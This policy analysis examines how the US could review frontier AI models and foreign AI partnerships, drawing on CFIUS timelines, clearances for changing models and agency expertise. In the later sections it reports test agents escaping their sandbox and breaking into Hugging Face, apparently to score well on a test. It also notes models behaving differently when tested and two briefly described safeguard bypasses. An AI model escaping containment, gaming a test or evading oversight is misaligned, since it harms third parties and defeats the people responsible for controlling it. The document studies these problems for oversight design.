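In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company based in the UAE. Microsoft's president joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. This was the reverse of the deals CFIUS reviews, since an American company was buying a stake in a foreign one. The Treasury has restricted some American investments in Chinese AI companies since January 2025, but that program does not cover the UAE.

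The American government nevertheless helped shape the deal. Microsoft and G42 signed a binding agreement, developed with both governments, on security and the responsible use of AI. G42 reportedly also agreed to remove Chinese equipment. It had a strong reason to accept because it needed American chips, which required licenses. Commerce thus obtained something like a mitigation agreement without statutory power over the investment itself.

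That method works only when a partner needs something the government controls. As licenses become easier to get, officials have less to bargain with. G42 no longer needs a license for each shipment, so Commerce would have less influence over a similar partnership today, until the company's approval comes up for renewal in April 2027.

Many partnerships involve neither chips nor shares. OpenAI's recent agreements in Abu Dhabi cover energy, investment and public services, according to Lee. If a foreign ministry uses a model that stays on American servers, existing law usually requires no review. The June order on Anthropic was an exception, and its legal basis was doubtful. Licensing a model's weights to a foreign company is an export, but after the repeal in November it needs an export license only if another rule applies or Commerce sends a letter requiring one. Joint research that the partners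 intend to publish is largely exempt from export controls.

A friendly government's hosted access to a model is fairly easy to end if something goes wrong, but handing over the weights is almost as hard to undo as publishing them, because the recipient can copy them. A review of partnerships should therefore start with those in which a foreign partner gets the weights, or enough technical help to build a comparable model.

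### Why Congress left joint ventures out of CFIUS

A bill introduced in November 2017 by Senators John Cornyn and Dianne Feinstein would have let CFIUS review deals in which an American critical-technology company gave a foreign partner both intellectual property and support in using it. The bill named joint ventures as an example and exempted ordinary sales to customers.

Cornyn argued that China was using joint ventures to acquire know-how that it could not get by buying companies. He thought export controls missed too much of this because their lists named particular technologies and lagged behind new ones. For example, the chipmaker AMD had licensed processor technology to joint ventures in China in 2016. The Treasury supported the bill.

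Large technology companies objected to this provision. Christopher Padilla, an IBM vice president, told the Senate Banking Committee in January 2018 that it would bring many ordinary business deals before CFIUS and duplicate export controls. He argued that the government should control a dangerous technology whatever form the deal took, preferably with allies, because otherwise foreign competitors would take the business.

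The objection succeeded, and in spring 2018 committees in both houses removed the provision. The final law left joint ventures abroad to export control. In exchange, Congress told Commerce and other departments to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that existing lists did not cover and to control their export. The section of the law that requires this also allows the interim controls that Lutnick cited against Anthropic in June 2026. That power therefore came partly from a compromise meant to keep CFIUS out of technology licensing.

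Padilla's argument was sound for technologies named on an export control list. It is weaker for AI because Commerce has removed the one entry written for model weights. The 2018 compromise assumed that export officials would keep the lists up to date. Kilcrease, of the Center for a New American Security, also found that CFIUS struggled to assess emerging technologies, and in 2023 she proposed a limited new power to list them for investment screening. Even if CFIUS reviewed partnerships, it would still be difficult to decide which technologies matter.

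ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, noted in its *Comments to the US Treasury Department Regarding the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) that China can require an American company to form a joint venture before it may sell there. ITIF would support requiring CFIUS approval for these ventures, but only if at least the European Union, Japan and South Korea adopted similar rules. Otherwise, it expected China to buy from other countries and American companies to lose the sales.

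### Should one committee review the whole deal?

Most proposals since 2018 have dealt with one kind of transaction at a time. In 2021, Cornyn and Senator Bob Casey proposed a committee to review deals that moved critical American capabilities to rival countries, but Congress did not pass their bill. Kilcrease recommended that a new Treasury office coordinate several agencies in screening American investments in Chinese technology, starting with semiconductors. Neither plan was designed for a partner like the UAE.

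The relationship with Abu Dhabi is the best argument for a broader review. MGX may get chips with help from a favorable Commerce policy and buy shares in American labs, and CFIUS may or may not review those purchases. OpenAI sells its services to the same government and plans to operate a data center there. Each arrangement may be acceptable alone, but together they could make an American developer depend on one foreign government for money, computing power and customers. No agency is specifically responsible for considering that combined dependence.

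The objection from 2018 still applies, though. Defense, State, Energy and Commerce already take part in both export licensing and CFIUS, so a new committee would have many of the same officials reviewing the same companies. It might also reach different conclusions from the existing reviews, so a company could get a chip license but be denied clearance, or face conflicting security conditions.

A new committee might also take on too much. Kilcrease worried about "mission creep" in CFIUS, which has had to handle problems only loosely connected to foreign investment because Congress had not passed laws on them. She recommended data privacy legislation, to relieve CFIUS of one such problem, and a stronger role for government lawyers in checking its reach. An AI committee with power over every international partnership would face the same pressure, since almost any large technology deal now involves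 AI.

For deals above a certain size, a single filing shared by Commerce and CFIUS would be easier to set up than a single committee. The parties would describe the chips, investments, model access and security arrangements, and the two bodies would keep their separate powers but appoint one agency to negotiate conditions. Congress would still need to extend review to transfers of model weights and other partnerships that no review covers now. The extra paperwork would matter less than it would for a model release, because large compute deals are few and the projects take years to build.

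### Would allies look for other suppliers?

A stronger review would give Washington another way to cut allies off from American AI. In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Woodward and Rogoyski, two researchers at the University of Surrey in Britain, argue that the June shutdown of Anthropic's models showed that this danger, until then theoretical, was real. Customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy. If a country relies on American models to defend its power grid or hospitals, losing access to those models is itself a security problem.

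According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and the cost of the leading models grows two to three and a half times each year. They therefore do not expect most countries to train their own frontier models. They recommend that these countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, share resources with neighbors, and keep open-weight models as a backup.

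Restricting models is more likely to drive allies away than restricting chips. Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 or 2 percent as much advanced AI computing power as the United States in 2026. A country that wants thousands of good chips soon therefore has few alternatives to American companies, but someone who wants a capable model can download a Chinese one and keep it, whatever Washington or Beijing later decides. Harsh conditions on chip sales may cause resentment but little loss of business at first, while sudden limits on hosted models give customers an immediate reason to prepare an alternative.

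This argument is weaker against a predictable review than against the improvised decisions of 2026. Companies accept CFIUS partly because clearance is normally final, and allied customers could get a similar promise. An agreement could specify which breaches would end their access, give them notice, and let essential services continue while the governments discussed the problem. The UAE rule offers much less security, since G42's approval lasts only nine months and depends on an undefined condition. No guarantee could cover every emergency, but customers might accept that risk more readily if the United States limited its right to withdraw approval.

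## Can a review keep pace with model releases?

A three-month delay matters much more for a frontier model, which its developer may replace within that time, than for a data center that takes years to build. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, warned that an interagency review before release would be a "bureaucratic bottleneck that slows innovation". CFIUS publishes figures on how long its reviews take, which give a rough idea of how long a similar committee would need.

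### How fast CFIUS works

In 2025 CFIUS handled 140 declarations (the short form) and 207 notices, for a total of 347 filings. It cleared 92 of the declarations, asked for a full notice on 36, and could not reach a conclusion on 11. It investigated 114 of the notices. Companies withdrew 58 of those after the investigation had begun, and most filed again. Companies gave up seven deals, either because the committee found no terms that would remove the risk or because they refused the terms it offered.

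The committee's annual report also gives processing times:

| Step | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a declaration | 6.87 days | Not published |
| Answering a declaration | 30.1 days | 30 days |
| Notices that closed in the review stage | 45.4 days | 45 days |
| Notices that closed in an investigation | 82.8 days | 91 days |

These times are very close to the legal limits of 30, 45 and 90 days. They can go slightly over because a deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next business day. Even the simplest cases usually took the full month, so an AI review with a 30-day limit would probably take about 30 days, even for models that turn out to raise no concerns.

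The real wait can be much longer. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) points out that the official figures count only days when the legal clock was running and treat a refiled notice as a new one. Each refiling starts a new 45-day review, and often another 45-day investigation, according to Latham & Watkins' *6 Key Takeaways From the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). Two full rounds can take 180 days, not counting any extension or presidential decision. Companies refiled 18 percent of notices in 2023 and 25 percent in 2025.

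### Deadlines and real release dates

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and about nine weeks later, on June 9, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Suppose the government had reviewed both releases, and each review had to end on the day the first outside users got the model. The table shows when Anthropic would have had to file for the June release and how long that review would have overlapped with the one for Mythos Preview. The last column adds two OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 went to its first partners on June 26, and Astra was out by early September.

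| Length of review | Filing date for the June 9 release | Overlap with the Mythos Preview review | Most reviews open at once, both companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | May 10 | None | 2 |
| 45 days | April 25 | None | 2 |
| 90 days | March 11 | About 4 weeks | 3 |
| 120 days | February 9 | About 8 weeks | 3 |

A real committee would have had more cases than the table shows, because it omits the two companies' other models and every other developer. But the number of cases would probably not be the main problem. Multiplying CFIUS's 2025 filings by its average processing times suggests it had about 50 cases open on a typical day. A frontier model would need much more technical work than most of those deals, so the comparison shows only that a committee can handle many cases at once.

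Under a 90-day review, Anthropic would have had to submit its June model about four weeks before anyone outside the company had used the April one. If every model waited 90 days and reviewers could work on several at once, Anthropic could still have released one every nine weeks, but each would have been three months older when customers got it.

That delay hurts a developer most when its rivals do not have to wait. The August framework exempts open-weight models, including those from China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the government's June interventions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Reviewing every American developer equally would not solve this problem.

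### How 90 days became 30

The White House had already argued about the length of a review in May. The draft executive order would have given agencies up to 90 days with a model. The aim was more thorough testing, according to a former official who had seen the draft and was quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. The official said that companies did "a lot of hand holding" in earlier tests and explained what they expected a model to do, but that agencies now felt ready to take the model and examine it themselves.

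AI executives said they might not be ready to share models 90 days before release, according to PureSource News. Some companies wanted 14 days instead, The Portland Medium reported. The objection may have been practical as well as commercial, because a developer can still be changing a model's training and safeguards three months before release.

Trump canceled the signing on May 21. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk had all spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Senior aides then persuaded him that the administration could not delay a framework indefinitely, according to University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Sacks secured the 30-day limit and kept the process voluntary, according to a source cited in Axios'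 *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR Group, formerly counsel to Vice President Vance, called the change "a minor win for the tech industry" because the rest of the order was much the same.

The 30-day period looks more like a political compromise than an estimate of how long the tests take. The cut from the draft's 90 days may also be smaller than it appears. Gizmodo described the 90 days as ending at a model's wider release, while the signed order's 30 days end earlier, when trusted partners get the model.

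### Who controls the clock?

The official length of a CFIUS review excludes the wait before the committee accepts a filing. Declarations waited nearly seven days for acceptance in 2025, up from 4.2 the year before, according to Morgan Lewis' *More Filings, Not More Certainty* (2026). For notices, the committee took an average of 5.35 business days to comment on a draft and another 3.44 to accept the final version. Together, these steps add almost two weeks, not counting the time companies spend on revisions.

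The June order sets no deadline for the NSA Director to decide whether a model is covered, so a developer might wait weeks for an answer before the 30-day period begins. A better rule would start the 30-day period when the developer submits the model and its test results, and give officials a few days to point out anything missing. Developers could save time by submitting an early version, but reviewers might then test a different version from the one customers eventually use.

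CFIUS used its 15-day extension in one case in 2023, two in 2024 and eight in 2025. Refiling adds far more time, and a company that expects a refusal may feel it has to refile. An AI review could allow at most one refiling, or require officials to explain in writing why they need more time.

Three lapses in government funding froze CFIUS deadlines for more than 120 days in total. The longest, from February 14 to April 30, 2026, affected only parts of the Department of Homeland Security, but it stopped deadlines for the whole committee. Under joint review, one department's funding problem can thus delay decisions that the others are ready to make. Homeland Security also helped lead the design of the new AI framework. The June order has no provision for a government shutdown, but it also does not require developers to wait for an answer.

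The most important rule is the one that determines what happens when a deadline passes without a decision. According to Steptoe's *Insights From the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report*, companies get no safe harbor when CFIUS cannot reach a conclusion on a declaration. They can often complete the deal anyway, but the government might undo it later. De Mooy's proposal would allow a model's release by default if the deadline passed. Rasser would apply a similar rule to restrictions on models, which would lapse if officials missed their deadlines.

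If officials' silence counts as refusal, they can block a model without giving a reason. Loesel describes how this happened in China, where what was meant to be a light check of AI services gradually became a license as regulators began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its politics.

If models can be released by default when the review deadline passes, officials who are running out of time may refuse a model just to be safe, or press the developer to refile "voluntarily". An overworked office might also let a dangerous model through, and that mistake would be permanent if the weights were open. A sensible rule would let hosted models go ahead when time runs out, but require a written decision before a developer publishes weights that tests have shown to be dangerous.

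### Testing in parallel

Supporters reply that much of the review need not add time. Developers already spend weeks on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. Rasser proposes a 30-day review before release and expects most of it to run alongside red-teaming. Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI early access to models since 2024, so the review would not require a new kind of cooperation.

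The release of GPT-5.6 suggests that early contact with officials does not remove all of the delay. OpenAI had briefed officials for about a month before the limited preview began, and the public still waited another 13 days. The case is only a partial test, because briefings are not the same as testing and the government had no settled procedure at the time. If reviewers find a serious flaw, the developer will also need time to fix it and retest the model, but that delay has a clear benefit.

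More reviewers would make a 30-day limit harder to meet. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's assessments of models. It says the extra time and money required would be manageable because the centers already have Defense Department contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

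### Fast lanes

The declaration was meant to speed up easy CFIUS cases, but the results have been mixed. In 2025 the committee cleared only 66 percent of declarations, down from 78 percent the year before, while the share that led to a request for a full notice rose from 15 to 26 percent. A company that gets such a request has already spent a month on the declaration and must then begin the longer process.

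The Treasury also started a Known Investor pilot program in 2025. It collects detailed information from foreign investors before they have a deal to file, so that officials don't start from scratch each time. Morgan Lewis has found no measurable time savings so far. An older exemption lets some investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand skip mandatory filing, but they rarely use it because its conditions are so complicated (Heifetz and Grotto, 2025, *CFIUS and the "America First" Investment Policy*).

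A similar program could work better for AI, because the same few companies would file again and again. Officials could keep a record of each developer's security, monitoring and earlier test results, and examine only what was new. But a new developer without a record would wait longer than OpenAI for the same decision, and Nolan reported that small developers already object to a framework they cannot read. It would be fairer to base faster review on the model, so that any developer whose model scored well below the danger threshold could get an answer within a week.

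Quick answers would also help companies that never need a full review. Heifetz, himself a CFIUS lawyer, and Grotto consulted dozens of CFIUS lawyers and wrote that more than 10,000 deals a year fall within the committee's jurisdiction. They believe the largest burden is probably the effort of deciding whether to file, though they do not put a dollar figure on it. This decision is harder for AI developers because the threshold for a covered model is classified, so a company near it can find out whether its model is covered only by asking.

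### A 72-hour emergency review

Rasser's emergency plan sets much shorter deadlines. If someone reported a credible and acute threat from a model, a new AI security agency would have 72 hours to check the report. It could then issue a temporary order, and it would have to publish or deliver a written determination within 30 days, after independent validation.

Rasser calls the three-day emergency review "claim triage". The agency would test one specific claim, such as Amazon's report that it had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and compare the result with what it had learned about the model before release. It would not have time for a full evaluation of a frontier model, which can take developers months. For a narrow flaw, the developer might only have to install a fix and monitor use, while a more serious flaw could lead to restricted access or, at worst, an emergency order.

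According to Rasser, Lutnick's letter in June 2026 came at the end of a 24-hour scramble. Under Rasser's plan, officials would have taken up to two days longer, and customers could have kept using the models in the meantime. If Amazon's claim had turned out to be narrow, Anthropic might have fixed the safeguard without shutting anything down.

The plan has two weaknesses. Officials would have 30 days to write their determination, so a temporary order could last longer than the 18 days the models were actually offline. The agency would also have nothing to compare a claim with if it had never tested the model. Rasser cites more than 40 evaluations by CAISI as evidence that quick checks are possible. Those evaluations show that CAISI has experience, but not that it can reach a reliable answer in three days.

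### Is a delay better than a shutdown?

Rasser argues that a scheduled review is less of a burden than a sudden shutdown because companies can plan for a review, while nobody can predict what a shutdown would cost. He gives no dollar figures for either, but the number of days lost allows a rough comparison.

If a developer releases four models a year and each waits 30 days for review, its customers spend 120 days a year waiting for a better model. One shutdown like the one in June leaves them for 18 days without a model they already use. The reviews therefore do more harm overall than the shutdown unless a day without a working model is nearly seven times as bad as a day spent waiting for a new one. That may be the case, because customers who are waiting still have the old model, while Legion LegalTech told a court that losing access threatened its survival.

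If three quarters of each review ran in parallel with the developer's own tests, the extra wait would fall to 30 days a year. The reviews would then be worthwhile if losing a working model for a day were at least 1.7 times as bad as waiting a day for a new one. Trusted partners can also use the waiting time to repair their systems.

However, this comparison holds only if a review would have prevented the shutdown. US officials helped test Fable 5 before its release and did not find the technique that Amazon found, so a longer review might have missed it too. The emergency procedure addresses the June problem more directly. Apart from some testing before release, it places no burden on developers until someone reports a threat. The two or three weeks that Ball and Frazier proposed for testing might be enough to give officials a basis for comparison.

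A 90-day review of hosted models is hard to justify on the evidence so far. A longer wait is easier to justify when a developer plans to publish a dangerous model's weights, because a 72-hour review after publication could not undo the release.

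## Can a single clearance cover a model that keeps changing?

A review can describe a model only as it was during the tests. A CFIUS case normally concerns one event, such as Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, after which the government only had to check that the new owner kept its promises. A developer that offers hosted access can change its model at any time after launch, and customers may not notice. For example, when Anthropic brought back Fable 5 in July 2026, the model had the same name as in June but a new classifier guarding it.

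### How a cleared model changes

The most obvious change is further training. De Mooy points out that some forms of it use little computing power but can still change what a model can do, so a threshold based on computing power would miss them.

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and give the model new tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run its own programs. The developer can split a task among many copies of the model, or pair the model with a different one. The reviewers' test results would still be accurate for the weights, but the product could now do more.

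Sometimes users find a better way to use a model that the developer hasn't changed. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to approve AI models much as the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs, gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks a model to reason step by step. The technique immediately improved every model capable enough to use it.

Under the U.S. Code, a foreign investor who gains new rights in an American business may be making a new covered transaction, which CFIUS can review. If the investor's rights stay the same, a technical breakthrough at the business does not give the committee grounds for another review. A fund cleared in 2022 to buy a small stake in an AI lab would therefore still be cleared today, even though the lab's models would be far more powerful.

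### What a safe harbor would protect

If officials had formally cleared Fable 5 under CFIUS-style rules before its June release, the clearance would have stood even after Amazon found a way around the model's safeguards, as long as Anthropic hadn't known about the flaw and had kept to any agreement. Officials would have had to restrict the model under another law, as Commerce Secretary Lutnick did with export controls.

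A safe harbor would also need to define what it covers. If it covered a product by name, the developer could release a much more capable model under the same name and keep the protection. Limiting it to a specific set of weights and safeguards would prevent this, but every update would then end the protection, even one that fixed a security flaw, and developers might delay fixes to avoid another review. A sensible rule would exempt changes that only strengthen safeguards.

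For hosted models, a narrower promise would make more sense. Officials could agree not to punish a developer for releasing a version they had cleared, and to give written reasons before restricting it, but keep the power to act on new evidence. Developers would get less certainty than companies get from CFIUS, but they have little now, since Lutnick reserved the right to restrict Anthropic's models again if circumstances changed.

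The power to reopen a clearance is much less useful once a model's weights are published, because nobody can retrieve the copies. Other people would also keep changing the model, and the developer could not control how. The public would therefore lose little if the developer's clearance were fully final, but reviewers would have to consider before granting it what others could turn the weights into.

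### Should a review wait for a release?

All of this assumes that the danger begins when customers get the model. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, agents built on those models escaped their restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, apparently to do well on the test. The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

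OpenAI (2026) explained that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test because it wanted to measure the most they could do. The models included GPT-5.6 and a more capable research prototype that the company never intended to release and has since shut down and encrypted. A review triggered by a planned release would not have covered the prototype.

Officials had spent weeks on a kind of review of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had set its public launch for July 9, the day the attack began. They reviewed the version that customers would use, so their approval, if that is the right word, was little evidence of what the same model might do inside the company with weaker safeguards and a stronger partner.

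Drawing on OpenAI's own technical report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed, or failed to act on, several indications that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. In a lawsuit filed in November, California alleges that OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026).

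Most of the review proposals would have done little about models that keep changing. The Senate bill of December 2024 did not count a developer's own use of a model as deployment. The process under the June 2026 executive order is voluntary and ties the government's 30 days with a model to its release.

*Certified Safe* would start oversight much earlier, requiring developers to get the regulator's authorization before training any model above 10^26 operations. To get it, a developer would have to forecast the model's abilities, put safety measures in place and show that its data centers were secure. The regulator would also have to approve each later stage. Even so, the proposal lists unauthorized use inside a company as one of its main enforcement problems. It also assumes that developers release a new generation every one to two years, but Anthropic announced two major models about nine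 weeks apart in 2026.

Requiring clearance for every internal model would therefore be very slow. Testing would also be a problem, because the Hugging Face attack began during a test of dangerous abilities, and reviews depend on such tests. If developers could not run a model until it was cleared, reviewers would have no results to judge. Government testers could run the model themselves, but they would have to contain it too.

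Regulating the conditions of testing would be more practical than approving every prototype. Before testing agents, a developer could be required to show that it had isolated the test environment and that someone was watching the agents. Officials could inspect those arrangements. Release would still be a good time to decide who may use a model, but the model may already have done harm by then.

### Conditions that continue after clearance

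CFIUS handles continuing risks mainly through mitigation agreements. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, it adopted conditions for 25 of the notices filed in 2025, but only 15 of those were deals cleared under a mitigation agreement. Most of the others involved abandoned deals or temporary protections during a review. At the end of the year, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, most from earlier years.

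Some of the conditions could be adapted for AI. For instance, companies may have to tell the government before they change where they store data, and wait to hear that it does not object. A developer could have to give notice before retraining a cleared model, giving it new tools or loosening a filter.

The monitoring does not look strong enough for that job. Agencies made 40 site visits in 2025, about one for every six agreements, and the law firm Pillsbury noted that this was roughly half the previous year's 79. Agencies also have other checks, such as companies' own reports and outside audits. CFIUS materially changed only four agreements in 2025, while an agreement about a frontier model might need changing every few months. It also acknowledges that many breaches bring no penalty, and its report discloses no fines for 2025.

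The US government has also turned against long-lasting conditions. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the Trump administration said in February 2025 that it would favor agreements companies can complete within a set time over "perpetual and expensive compliance obligations". But conditions on a hosted model would have to last as long as people used it.

The TikTok case shows how hard it can be to agree on conditions for software that changes constantly. In 2020, President Trump ordered the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up Musical.ly, an American business it had bought. ByteDance sued, and a court paused the case in February 2021 so the two sides could negotiate, as the Supreme Court recounted in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Officials held dozens of meetings and considered scores of draft terms over more than two years, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. They then decided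 the proposed agreement would not reduce the risk enough.

The company's plan, Project Texas, included storing American users' data in the United States, setting up an independent board and letting officials examine its code. Fortune (2026) reported that the plan did not satisfy politicians either, and in 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell the app or face a ban.

TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture in January 2026, with ByteDance keeping just under 20 percent. Axios reports that the venture has to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. Silver Lake, one of the venture's owners, says it has also promised transparency reports and outside certification. FDD (2026), a think tank that takes a hard line on China, was not reassured. It noted that ByteDance employees had allegedly reached American data despite the earlier barriers, and it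 wanted Congress to find out how the venture licenses the algorithm from ByteDance.

An American AI developer might reach an agreement more easily than ByteDance did, because officials feared that the Chinese government could give ByteDance orders, and conditions on software could not remove that fear. Two years of drafting is still a concern, since a developer that released a model every nine weeks would release eleven in that time.

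### When does a change need a new review?

Officials could let a clearance lapse once the model had changed enough, instead of supervising every change, but they would have to define "enough". Computing power is easy to measure, and regulators have used it to decide when a modification is significant. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Companies can tell in advance whether they will cross such a threshold, but a new tool or a round of training that used little computing power would fall below it.

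For a security review, it would be better to define a material change by what the model can do and what restrains it. A developer might have to return to the reviewers in any of these cases:

- The model's score on a test of a dangerous ability rises by more than a set margin above the version they cleared.
- The developer weakens a safeguard that they relied on.
- The model gets tools, or a group of users, that the clearance excluded.
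- Someone shows that the cleared version could already do more than the tests found.

An updated model has to be compared first with the cleared version, because a developer could otherwise exceed any limit through a series of small changes. Officials would need the power to repeat some of the tests, since the developer would run most of them and would have a reason to find no material change.

Regulators could approve some changes to a model in advance, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medical software. Since Congress changed the law in 2022, makers of medical devices have been able to ask the agency to approve a plan for future updates that describes the changes, the tests each one must pass, and the risks. Under such a plan, a company whose software looks for tumors in scans could retrain it on new images and release the update without applying again, as long as the software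 still met the agreed standard of accuracy.

A single clearance can more easily cover changing software if the software has only one job. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and further training for one may improve its abilities in another. *Certified Safe* suggests a partial answer. Before training, the developer would predict the model's test scores at several points and give a range for each. If the model did better than predicted, the regulator might pause the training or examine the model more closely. A plan for updates could work the same way and allow any retrained version whose scores stayed within the range. Developers would want a wide range, so reviewers would have to set its upper end well below the level they considered dangerous.

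### Incidents and groups of agents

Tests will miss some dangers, so officials also need to hear about incidents. But a developer cannot report an attack it hasn't noticed, so a reporting rule would have to come with a duty to monitor. OpenAI may have missed its models' attack on Hugging Face at first. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity, but Forlini, citing Reuters, wrote that the company realized its models were to blame only after Hugging Face's announcement.

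The rule should also cover near misses. OpenAI's earlier warning signs might not have counted as serious incidents, but officials would have learned more about its test environments from them than from a description of its safeguards. One bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after receiving a report of a serious incident.

After a report, someone would have to investigate before officials could decide whether to withdraw a clearance. The Decoder reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, says independent investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data. A company may not want to allow this. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some heavily edited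 documents.

Investigators would also have to examine models in combination. OpenAI said a combination of its models had driven the attack, so testing each one alone might not have revealed the danger.

De Mooy wants reviewers to examine whole systems of agents as well as single models, because she thinks the abilities that matter increasingly come from models working together. Reviewers would check which models can call which others, what tools and data the agents can reach, and how one failure could cause more. Whoever assembled the system would be accountable for it, even if another company had trained the model. *Certified Safe* deliberately limits its process to the model, excluding systems that others build with it.

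A committee could not review every such system, because any customer with some programming skill can build one. It could start with systems the developer itself sells or runs on a large scale. For the rest, it could set conditions on the access the developer provides, such as a limit on how many agents one unverified customer may run at once. De Mooy accepts that the first framework need not solve the problem, but thinks it should at least acknowledge it.

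### One model, three updates

A made-up example shows how differently the rules would work. In March, a committee clears a hosted model that scores 40 out of 100 on a test of hacking ability. It considers a score of 60 dangerous. The developer then makes three updates:

1. In May, it retrains the model, which now scores 47.
2. In July, it retrains the model again, and the score rises to 54.
3. In September, it leaves the weights alone but adds new tools and lets copies of the model work in teams. The model by itself still scores 54, but a team scores 68.

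| Rule | May | July | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS-style safe harbor for the product | No review | No review | No review |
| Mitigation agreement requiring notice of retraining | Officials can object | Officials can object | No notice, unless the agreement mentions tools |
| New review after a gain of 10 points over the last cleared version | No review | Review | Review only if the test includes tools and teams |
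| Pre-approved plan for retraining, up to a score of 50 | Goes ahead | Review | Review, because the plan does not cover new tools |
| Incident reporting alone | Nothing until something goes wrong | Nothing until something goes wrong | Nothing until something goes wrong |
| Review of agent systems | No review | No review | Review |

Only the September update takes the product past the danger level, yet it is the one update that a rule about training would not cover. If the developer compared each version only with the one before, the July update would also go unreviewed, because each round of retraining added just seven points.

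The pre-approved plan does best. It lets the harmless May update go ahead at once and sends the other two to review. With a 30-day limit on each review, the developer would wait up to 60 days in total, compared with 90 if every update needed clearance. But this works only if the reviewers thought to leave new tools out of the plan and the test measures hacking ability well. Incident reporting would be a useful addition because it doesn't depend on either condition.

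These rules wouldn't help much if the committee had let the developer publish the weights in March. Anyone could then have retrained the model, added the tools and run copies of it in teams without telling the committee. So before clearing a version that scored 40, the reviewers would have had to consider whether other people could raise its score to 68.

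## Do the reviewing agencies have the technical skill?

Predicting what other people could do with a model is one of the hardest parts of a review, and few people in the US government are trained to do it. CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, had about 30 staff in July 2026. Other agencies have expertise that CAISI lacks, so a committee might do better than any one of its members if the experts get enough time, money and access to the models.

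### What reviewers have to find out

Reviewers first try to find out the worst a model can do, which testers call eliciting its abilities. A few simple questions will usually produce too low a score, so testers have to strip away the safeguards, add tools and try many times, as a determined attacker would. Developers sometimes give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards for this purpose, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

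A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of the company's own safety assessment. An agency that sees a model for only a few weeks will probably have at least as much trouble with this problem.

The safeguards need a separate test, in which reviewers attack them as a criminal or a foreign intelligence service would. CAISI has had some success at this. In earlier work with Anthropic, it found that users could get past the safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed something or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic fixed both flaws.

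Reviewers also have to estimate how much the model adds to what attackers can already do. Anthropic and the government disagreed about this in June 2026, when the company said that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. A test score cannot settle such a dispute, because reviewers also need to know what other tools attackers have, how skilled they are and which targets are poorly defended. Much of that information is secret.

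### Which agency knows what?

The table shows what four agencies could contribute to a review and what the June 2026 executive order asks of them.

| Agency | What it could contribute | Role under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests of unreleased models and their safeguards | Advice, through its parent agency, NIST |
| NSA | Classified hacking tests; intelligence on foreign attackers | Helps write the test and decides which models are covered |
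| CISA | Knowledge of weak points in power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure | Helps write the test and advises on which models are covered |
| Energy Department laboratories | Nuclear weapons expertise; secure supercomputers | None listed |

No agency in the table could review a frontier model alone. A weapons physicist could tell whether a model's design for a nuclear weapon would work, but might not know how to get the model's best answer. For biological weapons, the reviewers would also need health officials, who have no listed role in the order.

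### CAISI's record and budget

CAISI would probably do most of the testing, since it has the most experience with unreleased models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations and had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But the number of evaluations doesn't show how thorough they were or how often they changed what a company released.

Published figures for its budget differ:

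- $10 million a year in mid-2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*.
- About $30 million in total since 2024, according to Rasser, writing in July 2026.
- $15 million, according to Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way that relies on an analysis from May 2026.
- $10 million a year in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

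All four figures come to between $10 million and $15 million a year, though the sources may be counting different things. Britain's AI Security Institute has eight to ten times as much.

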